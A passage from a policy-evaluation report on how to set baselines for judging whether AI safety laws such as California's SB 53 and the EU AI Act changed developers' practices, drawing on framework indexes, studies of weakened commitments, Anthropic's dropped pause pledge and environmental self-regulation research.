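A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence of a practice, so the company may still carry it out. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company that describes in detail how it guards its model weights could help a thief. The low score on security is therefore better evidence of what companies publish than of how safe the weights are.

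Scores can also overstate what a company did. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

Gaps in disclosure become a serious problem when the law under study requires disclosure. Suppose that just before the law in the invented case applies, 70 firms commission outside tests but only 40 say so publicly. The law requires firms to do both, and a year later 80 firms do. A score built from public documents would show an increase of 40 firms, although only 10 more firms were testing. SB 53 and the AI Act both require companies to publish some information, so any baseline built from public documents before those duties applied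 carries this risk.

A law can also lead companies to disclose more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels. Mistral AI, for instance, has published no safety framework, but it signed the whole Code of Practice. If it has sent the AI Office a framework under the Code, a count of public frameworks would not include that one.

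### How specific the frameworks are

Text is easier to measure because a published framework is the same for every reader. In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues rated the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a company that says it "may" do something a lower score than one that says it "will". They left out model cards and research papers because these can describe something a company did once and never promised to repeat.

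Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing anything. Even that score is only a little over half because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that industries with decades of practice might meet. The low scores are a poor guide to whether frameworks improved or declined.

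Strong written commitments can also be easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers consider the frontier scored highest. The researchers suggest that other companies could learn from these, or that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to deliver. G42, the Emirati company, came third overall with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

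Companies can rank differently when scored on their practices rather than their written commitments. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers evidence such as model cards and safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring released models. The 65 criteria also don't measure whether a commitment is a good one. A company can score well for defining a clear danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would pass.

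xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and their scores fell on several criteria. xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but the new version said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

### How the text changed

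In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured such changes systematically. He collected every public version he could retrieve from the same 12 developers. Seven had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across the resulting 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however loosely. For each commitment in the older version, coders looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. They then looked for new commitments.

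A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firm the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone did not count. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and no longer specified how much acceleration would cross the threshold, and the coders marked this change as a weakening.

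Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, or 75%. Zhu's tables allow a breakdown by developer and date:

| Date of newer version | Developer and versions | Material changes to existing commitments | Share weakened, removed or moved | New commitments | Share of all material changes not identified (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 22 | 56% |
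| Feb 2025 | xAI, first to second draft | 1 | 100% | 0 | No account |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% |
| Aug 2025 | xAI, draft to final | 27 | 63% | 7 | No account |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 8 | 75% |
| Dec 2025 | xAI, second final version | 4 | 25% | 5 | No account |
| Feb 2026 | Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 26 | 67% |
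| Apr 2026 | Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% |
| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 11 | 48% |
| Jun 2026 | xAI, third final version | 34 | 71% | 10 | No account |
| Jul 2026 | Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% |

The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta, so it is not the share of all changes that made frameworks weaker. If the new commitments count as strengthenings, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%. Neither calculation measures whether a framework became weaker overall, since ten new promises about paperwork would not make up for dropping a promise to pause training.

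The last column covers how developers described their revisions. For eight of the 12 pairs, the developer published an account of the changes, such as a list or a blog post. Zhu's strict standard requires the account to let readers learn which commitment changed and in which direction. By that standard, the accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes. Under a lenient standard, which requires only a mention of the kind of commitment affected, the share falls to 30%. Under the strict standard, developers left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unidentified. An evaluator who reconstructs old commitments from such accounts will therefore tend to miss weakenings, and should compare the full texts instead.

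Zhu also split the revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53 began to apply. Weakenings fell from 78% of changes to existing commitments before that date to 72% after it, while the share of material changes left unidentified rose from 60% to 67%. These differences are very weak evidence about the law's effect, as Zhu acknowledges. The second comparison uses three revisions from before the date and five from after it, mostly by different companies. The cutoff also puts xAI's version of December 30, 2025, in the "before" group by two days, although Newsom had signed SB 53 three months earlier.

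### How far to trust coding by language models

Language models did much of this coding. Zhu wrote the rules, a version of Claude helped with the first pass, and Zhu then settled the unclear cases. The same model repeated the coding three times without seeing its earlier answers, and two other versions of Claude coded a sample of 50 commitments. No one other than Zhu coded any of it by hand.

The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the three repeats scored at least 0.9 with one another on both questions. Agreement was much lower on whether a developer had announced a change. The two other versions of Claude scored only about 0.6 against Zhu's final answers, below the 0.667 researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether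 an announcement was full or partial.

Zhu's corrections to the disputed cases lowered the lenient figure for unidentified changes from 53% to 30%, the strict figure from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments loosened them therefore seems fairly reliable, while the lenient figure depends heavily on judgment. But models from one family can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with independent human coders would be.

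Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies under study. The models show no obvious bias in its favor, since Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings. Without its revisions, weakenings would make up 67% of the total.

Developers revised their published frameworks both before and after each law applied. An evaluator who assumes that, without a law, a company would still promise in 2026 what it promised in 2024 may therefore set the baseline too high. The revisions don't show that developers became less careful in practice. A company can simplify its public text and keep its internal procedures, or leave the text unchanged and stop following it.

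### Two indexes that come out repeatedly

A baseline is more useful if someone measures the same thing again later. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023. Six months later, CRFM scored 14 developers on the same indicators. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* reports that the average has since fallen from 58 to 40. It dates the fall to 2026, but the latest edition of the transparency index came out in December 2025.

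The fall in the average score does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the index also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter. The 13 companies in this edition include DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, all scored for the first time, and their inclusion alone could have lowered the average. The team also changed how it collected evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while for the latest edition seven companies submitted reports and the team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

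The AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute publishes it, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven of these companies received grades in each of the last three editions. The July 2025 grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the December grades come from the edition covered in Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025).

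| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

The trend depends on the starting date. Between July 2025 and July 2026, three of the seven companies improved and one got worse. Between December 2025 and July 2026, one improved and four got worse. SB 53 began to apply between the last two editions, so a careless comparison could suggest that safety declined under the law.

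Several changes in the index could explain part of the shift in grades. Two of the latest edition's 37 indicators are new, covering safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, so a grade can change because they became more worried about an issue. Before grading, they received a summary of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and other rules require. The Institute told them not to use it as a scoring guide, but it may still have influenced what they expected of companies.

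The grades also mix the three levels of evidence, because the Institute counts signing the Code of Practice or the Seoul commitments as an indicator, alongside the quality of a company's framework and whether outsiders tested its models before release. Like Wang and colleagues, the Institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI declined for the first time.

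The report that accompanies the grades finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this to mean that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. If so, the remaining promises might not have lasted without a law.

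### Which measurements could serve as a baseline

The right measure depends on what the law requires. If it requires developers to publish a safety framework, publication dates are enough to set the baseline. All 12 companies in Zhu's collection had published one before SB 53 applied, so the law could not increase the number of them that had done so. Any effect on publication would have to come from other companies publishing frameworks, or from companies keeping a framework online that they would otherwise have withdrawn.

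Zhu's collection is the best available baseline for what frameworks contain. Its dated texts go back to September 2023, so an evaluator can choose almost any starting point and score each text the same way. Stelling and colleagues' published criteria would suit this. Their scores already provide one reading, and every version they rated dates from before Newsom signed SB 53. Zhu's percentages are less suitable as a baseline because they describe how much text changed between versions, not how strong it was at the start. Neither study has a comparison group of similar developers outside the reach of these laws, so a later change in scores could have causes other than the laws.

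To measure disclosure, an evaluator can compare the first two editions of the transparency index using only the developers that appear in both. The December 2025 edition is better treated as the start of a new series. It came after the AI Act's duties on models applied and before SB 53 did, so it could serve as a measurement from just before the California law applied, but not from before the European duties did. The missing-disclosure problem also matters less for this measure, because a developer that doesn't disclose what it has a duty to publish is failing to comply.

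It is harder to set a baseline for testing. The answers that Wang and colleagues collected could become a baseline for December 2024 if someone scored the same indicators again. To learn whether the White House pledges changed anything, a researcher would have to apply the indicators to what the companies had published by July 2023, and some of those documents have probably disappeared. The AI Safety Index's overall grades cannot serve as a baseline for testing, but some of the evidence behind them might. The Institute publishes that evidence indicator by indicator, and it surveys companies about outside testing before release, including their financial ties to the testers. An evaluator could track the answers of companies that keep responding.

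There is no usable public baseline for the security of model weights. The Future of Life Institute does not try to assess it because companies rarely disclose enough, and the 17% average from Wang and colleagues mostly reflects that lack of disclosure. An evaluator would need access to company records, or to what regulators and auditors have seen, from both before and after the law applied.

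## Deciding whether an early change was caused by the law

After measuring an early change, an evaluator has to decide whether the law caused it. In the invented case, the law's effect is 60 percentage points if it did and 10 if it didn't. Companies rarely publish their reasons for changing, and those that do may leave some out. The evaluator therefore has to work out what each possible reason would lead companies to do, then check which of those things they did.

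### Four explanations for early action

| Why firms acted early | What an evaluator would expect to find | Is it an effect of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| They were preparing for a duty they knew was coming | The work follows details of the final text, covers only what the law covers, and speeds up as the application date nears | Yes |
| They hoped to prevent or soften a law | Promises appear while lawmakers are undecided, ask less than the draft law would, and come with lobbying | Yes, if this law was the threat |
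| Customers, staff, investors or their own safety concerns pushed them | The change follows accidents, contracts or more capable models, and also happens where no law is coming | No |
| Lawmakers copied what leading firms already did | The practice is older than the draft, and only firms that lagged behind change later | No, for the firms that lawmakers copied |

The first safety frameworks seem to have come mainly from concerns about safety, and lawmakers then copied them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped devise the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such policies as a first step that cautious developers could take on their own, and predicts that voluntary commitments will not be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to try out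 practices that regulators could later require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did.

Still, the prospect of regulation may have played some part. Karnofsky points out that scaling policies appeared in 2023, when the chances of aggressive regulation seemed close to their peak.

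A company can also act early because it wants a law. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied the 33/50 Program, note that firms may cut pollution voluntarily to avoid boycotts, lawsuits or frequent inspections, but also in the hope of bringing about stricter standards that raise their rivals' costs more than their own. Similarly, a developer that already tests its models thoroughly loses little from a law that requires tests. If its example helped to produce the law, its early conduct belongs in the baseline.

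### Promises that keep a law away

Economists have studied the second explanation most formally. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models it as a game between an industry and the people who would benefit from regulating it, called consumers. Firms first choose how much to do voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend the money and effort needed to organize and lobby for a law. If they do, the two sides compete for influence and the government sets a standard. If they don't, the voluntary level remains in place.

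Suppose that in the invented case a law on outside testing would be worth $30 million to consumers, and a campaign to pass it would cost them $10 million. If firms do nothing, consumers gain a net $20 million by campaigning. But if firms voluntarily provide tests worth $21 million to consumers, a law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so consumers won't campaign and the firms will avoid the law. Firms will provide the tests if doing so costs them less than the law would.

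How much firms have to offer depends on how easily consumers could get a law passed. If a campaign costs $25 million, tests worth a little over $5 million are enough. If it costs more than $30 million, firms face no threat and have no reason to offer anything. If it costs only $2 million, they have to offer tests worth more than $28 million, almost the full $30 million the law would deliver. They may then stop trying to prevent the law and spend their money on weakening it. Voluntary action can therefore grow as a law becomes more likely, then shrink once firms think it is unavoidable.

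When firms make promises to head off a law, consumers can gain because they get most of the law's benefit without paying for a campaign to pass it. If the law passes anyway, promises that firms made because of that particular law are an anticipatory effect, even though the firms were trying to stop it.

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups to measure how serious the threat of regulation was. Firms cut their toxic releases more where membership was higher. This is decent evidence that political pressure matters, but places with many conservationists may also have more customers and employees who care about pollution.

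Governments may also ask for promises because they cannot pass a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presents a model in which such agreements can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. The White House commitments of 2023 could fit this account, since no federal law on frontier models was close to passing. So could the Joint Commitment of 2026, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. Under Lyon's model, an agreement between a government and an industry is poor evidence that the industry feared a law.

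There is better evidence that AI companies tried to influence laws directly. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition to SB 1047. Technology companies also took part in the discussions that led legislators to weaken SB 53 before it passed. None of this shows whether the companies published their safety frameworks for the same purpose.

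### What volunteers did in environmental programs

Environmental programs have a longer record than AI pledges, and researchers have compared companies that joined them with companies that didn't. The comparison is difficult because companies that choose to join may already be planning to improve.

EPA launched the 33/50 Program in 1991 but set its targets against 1988 releases, so it counted cuts that companies had made before they could join. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and adjusted for the kinds of firm that tended to join. They estimated that participation reduced releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993. The later studies that gave the program less credit differ from this one largely over what participants would have done without it, a question that AI pledges also raise.

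The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged its reputation. For years, the program had no real penalties for members that ignored it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found no evidence that members improved faster than other chemical firms, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for which firms chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. An evaluator who treated membership as early compliance would have assumed that it reduced pollution, when by this estimate it increased pollution.

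How early a company joins a voluntary program can also matter. Under the Climate Challenge program, which ran in the second half of the 1990s, American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that participants as a group did no better than other utilities. The early joiners, which had faced more political pressure, cut their emissions more, while the late joiners did little but shared the good publicity.

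Early signatories of the White House commitments scored higher than late ones, but without scores from before the pledges, nobody can tell whether the late signatories changed less.

### Anticipation without compliance

Firms can also react to a coming law without doing anything the law will require. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) tracked about 43,000 rules that American federal agencies had proposed since 1995. Agencies finalized about two-thirds of them, after 21 months on average, and withdrew the rest after 41 months on average. A company that prepared for every proposal would therefore often have wasted its money.

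The researchers used software to sort the proposals into 100 topics and measure how much each company discussed each topic in calls with investors. A company's exposure was roughly the number of pending proposals relevant to it. The researchers then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for industry trends and the rules it already had to follow.

Companies had higher overhead costs, lower profits and less capital investment when more proposals relevant to them were pending. The effects on costs and profits were stronger when rules were likely to become final or would be especially burdensome, which suggests that companies were preparing. Investment fell most when the proposals were unusual for the agency, which suggests that managers were waiting. An earlier version of *Follow the Pipeline*, based on 41,000 proposals that took two years on average to become final, reports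 that exposed companies also spent more on lobbying and held more cash. The 2024 abstract no longer mentions these results, so they may be less reliable.

Banks reacted similarly to the proposed Basel III rules, the international rules on bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, found evidence that affected banks lobbied against the proposal, strategically changed their financial reporting, and altered their business models to reduce their exposure to it.

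An AI developer could do all of this too. In the invented case, a firm that hires lobbyists, saves cash and postpones a data center is responding to the law, but a count of outside tests would show no change. For the AI Act, Yew and colleagues rely largely on examples from other fields, and note that researchers have so far documented little "avoision" in practice. An evaluator who finds no early compliance should therefore check lobbying records, investment and product plans before concluding that developers ignored the law.

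### Does the change match the law's text?

A close match between a company's policy and the law is strong evidence of anticipation only when it involves a detail that companies had no other reason to adopt. For example, SB 53 requires a company that changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic promised to do this in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, shortly before the law applied. Zhu found that the wording follows the statute almost verbatim. This is about as clear a case of anticipatory compliance as an evaluator is likely to find, though it concerns only paperwork.

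The rest of the document is harder to attribute. When Anthropic announced the framework, it described much of the content as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The test also does little to show how well a company examines its models, because SB 53 contains almost nothing on that subject to match. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

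Comparing a company's legal and voluntary documents can also help show whether the law affected its behavior. The compliance framework that Anthropic announced in December covers cyberattacks as well as nuclear and radiological threats. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy two months later. They suggest that the company may no longer have expected catastrophic harm from these sources. If so, the law could be keeping commitments in place that Anthropic would otherwise have dropped. To check this, an evaluator would need every version of the compliance framework. Anthropic had issued four by July 2026, and Zhu reports that it had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them.

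### Do covered firms change more than others?

If a law caused a change, the firms it covers should change more than similar firms it doesn't cover. SB 53 may allow this comparison because it requires a framework only from developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. A developer with revenue between the two figures had a reason to prepare until the threshold rose. If it kept working on a framework at the same pace as its larger competitors, SB 53 was probably not the reason. But very few frontier developers are likely to fall in that range, so this would be a case study of one or two companies.

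Finding a comparison group is even harder for European law, since it also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates published frameworks, but both had promised in Seoul to do so, and either may sell into Europe. Their frameworks are therefore weak evidence that developers published them even without American or European pressure.

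An evaluator could instead compare practices within the same company. Gamper-Rabindran could do something similar for the 33/50 Program because a mandatory phase-out covered only some of its chemicals. For AI, the comparison could be between practices that a law requires, such as reporting serious incidents, and ones it doesn't require, such as paying outsiders to find vulnerabilities. If a developer improved both at the same rate, a general concern for safety is the more likely cause. If only the required practice improved, the law looks more important, although the company may have moved staff to it from the other practice, which would make the law's net effect on safety smaller than the comparison suggests.

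### Does the change follow news about the law?

Companies that prepare for a law should respond when it becomes more or less likely to be enacted. An evaluator can list the dates when that likelihood changed suddenly, then check whether companies changed their conduct soon afterward. Unexpected events are the most useful, because companies may already have prepared for a vote or signature that everyone expected.

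Changes to safety frameworks are hard to attribute because companies take a long time to write them. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's February 2026 revision a year earlier. A framework may therefore reflect political news that is many months old, and a revision that appears days after a political event almost certainly has other causes.

Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on October 15, 2024, 16 days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new version loosened most of the commitments it changed. For example, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic could more easily lower its safeguards if a competitor had not adopted equivalent ones. The veto probably didn't prompt the loosening, because the company could hardly have planned, drafted and approved such a large revision in 16 days.

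A framework's publication date gives only the latest possible date for when a company decided to adopt it. Steps taken before publication are better evidence of when it decided. An evaluator with access to records could use the date of the first draft, of a contract with an outside tester, or of an advertisement for a compliance officer.

### Does the change reverse when the threat recedes?

If companies adopt a practice only because they expect a law, some should drop it when the law fails to pass. Others will keep it because they have already paid for the staff and equipment, so a practice that continues may still have begun because companies expected the law. Companies may also drop a practice for other reasons.

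The number of published frameworks grew after the veto of SB 1047, with a wave of new ones in February 2025. This growth does not rule out the bill as a cause of the earlier frameworks, because developers were still under pressure to publish. The Seoul deadline fell in that month, and the European duties on models were due to apply in August. Developers also had reason to expect another bill in California. In his veto message, Newsom insisted that safety protocols must be adopted, and he then convened a group of experts whose recommendations led to SB 53. Public evidence cannot show how much of the February wave was due to each of the Seoul deadline, the European duties, and the expectation of another Californian bill.

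The end of President Biden's executive order is no easier to interpret. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. That order told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. A more serious problem than the confusion over dates is that Biden's order required developers to report to the government privately, so an evaluator would need the Commerce Department's records to see whether they stopped. Public frameworks are a poor substitute because the order didn't require them.

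OpenAI loosened its framework that April, but developers loosened commitments after regulation advanced as well as after it suffered setbacks. Anthropic's February 2026 revision leaned just as heavily toward loosening, although California's law had just begun to apply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that competition steadily erodes voluntary commitments, because a developer that relaxes its standards puts pressure on the others to follow. When most revisions loosen commitments anyway, one that follows a veto or a revocation is weak evidence that the political event caused it.

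### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026, is the most detailed case because the company and the person who led the work both explained it at length. Version 3.0 drops the 2023 promise to pause if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and protection against theft by foreign governments is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

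Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company would find it very hard to meet the policy's highest requirements alone. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would help to coordinate safeguards by the time models were capable enough to trigger those requirements. On this account, the promise depended partly on an expectation that governments would eventually intervene, and Anthropic withdrew it when that expectation faded.

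Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, instead describes it mainly as a correction of design flaws. He thinks the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026 and did not prompt the change. One flaw was that if Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. He also says that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed, and that he considers both his own and the company's honest.

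Others emphasized competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology.

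Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One person who replied to Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had presented the policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it couldn't. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

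Whether Anthropic would really have paused matters a great deal for the baseline. If it wouldn't have, the revision changed little beyond the text of the policy. Anthropic also kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had introduced in May 2025. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the voluntary policy. If he is right, the extra resistance should be attributed to that policy rather than to a law.

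The revision also does not show that developers had published frameworks only because they feared regulation. By February 2026, the laws that require frameworks had become more certain, since SB 53 and the European duties applied and Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. But the prospect of a much stronger law that would bind every competitor had faded. Karnofsky notes that no legislature has come close to requiring developers to pause. At most, Anthropic made its old promise in anticipation of a stronger law that never passed. An evaluation of SB 53 should not count the dropped promise as a failure of the law, unless SB 53 itself gave Anthropic a reason to drop it.

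### Weakening a promise before it becomes enforceable

SB 53 could have given developers a reason to weaken their commitments before the law applied. Each company decides what its framework contains but must then follow it. A large developer that doesn't can face a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Previously, a company that broke an ambitious promise risked only embarrassment. A cautious lawyer might well recommend replacing "will" with "may" before the penalties take effect. Stelling and colleagues point out that vague, flexible language may suit a document that helps a company learn, but regulators need specific commitments to hold the company accountable.

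Suppose a firm in the invented case has promised ten outside tests for every release but usually carries out six. Shortly before a law makes the promise enforceable, the firm lowers it to seven, and then carries out all seven. A study of frameworks would find that the firm's commitments had fallen by 30%, while a study of conduct would find one more test per release. A study that took its first copy of the framework from just before the law applied would miss the reduction.

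The law may also discourage companies from talking about risk, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the safest response is to avoid the subject. Anthropic argued the opposite when it endorsed the bill. It warned that without a law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Both could be right, since a law can lead companies to promise less while making them keep more of their promises.

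So far, there is little sign that companies rushed to weaken their frameworks before the deadline. In Zhu's collection, the only revision between Newsom's signature and the day the law applied was xAI's at the end of December 2025, and it mostly strengthened or added commitments. Google DeepMind's revision in September 2025 loosened far more, but it appeared in the same month as the signature and soon after the European duties began to apply. Companies also had little need to hurry, because SB 53 still lets them weaken a framework if they publish the new version and justify it. A company that wrote its first framework with the law in mind could also have made it cautious from the start, which would leave no revision to count.

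Anthropic may have found another way to limit its legal risk. It told readers that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. If that separation holds up legally, Anthropic had less reason to fear penalties over its promise to pause, and enforceability is a less likely explanation for dropping it. If a court would treat the voluntary policy as part of the company's framework, or as a statement about how it manages risk, Anthropic had a stronger incentive to drop the promise. No public evidence shows which view Anthropic's lawyers took. Drafts of both documents and the legal advice behind them could settle the question, but an evaluator would probably need the powers of a regulator or court to obtain them.

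## Choosing the date at which "before" ends

In the invented case, the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is 10 points if the baseline comes from just before the law applied, and 45 if it comes from before anyone expected the law. The smaller number is often a mistake, but it can be the right answer to a narrower question. Policymakers with different questions need different cut-off dates. A foreign legislature considering a similar law needs to know everything the law changed, including what firms did while they waited for it. A legislature considering repeal needs to know what would change if the duty disappeared now, and a regulator that wants more investigators needs to know what enforcement adds.

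### The decision and its implementation

Piccininni and colleagues make these questions precise by separating the decision to adopt a policy, P, from its implementation, A. Each equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Y₁ is the outcome after the decision but before implementation, and Y₂ is the outcome after implementation. In the invented case, the outcome is the share of covered firms that commission tests. Y₁ is 70%, measured just before the law applies, and Y₂ is 80%, measured a year later.

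The effect of the decision is the difference between Y₂ and what it would have been if the government had never decided to legislate. The effect of implementation is the difference between Y₂ and what it would have been if the government had made the same decision but the duty had never taken effect.

This distinction clears up an assumption that many difference-in-differences studies make, called "no anticipation." Researchers usually mean that nobody changes their behavior early because they know a policy is coming. But the formula they write down states only that later implementation has no effect on Y₁. That is true of any policy, because causes don't come after their effects. Piccininni and colleagues therefore restate the assumption in terms of the decision:

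E[Y₁(P=1) | P=1] = E[Y₁(P=0) | P=1]

Here E is an average, Y₁(P=0) is what Y₁ would have been without the decision, and the bar restricts the average to places that decided to adopt the policy. In the invented case, the assumption holds only if 70% of covered firms would have commissioned tests had the government never planned a law. If covered firms would otherwise have behaved like the foreign firms, the figure would have been 35%, so the assumption fails.

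That failure does not by itself invalidate an estimate of the effect of implementation. The estimate requires only that, without implementation, the covered firms' share would have changed as much after Y₁ as the foreign firms' share, which stayed the same. Suppose the legislature cancels the requirement the night before it applies. If the covered firms keep the testers they have hired, their share stays at 70%, and 10 points is a correct estimate of the effect of implementation. If they instead dismiss their testers and their share falls back to 35%, the effect of implementation is 45 points, and the estimate is 35 points too low. The effect of the decision is 45 points in both cases.

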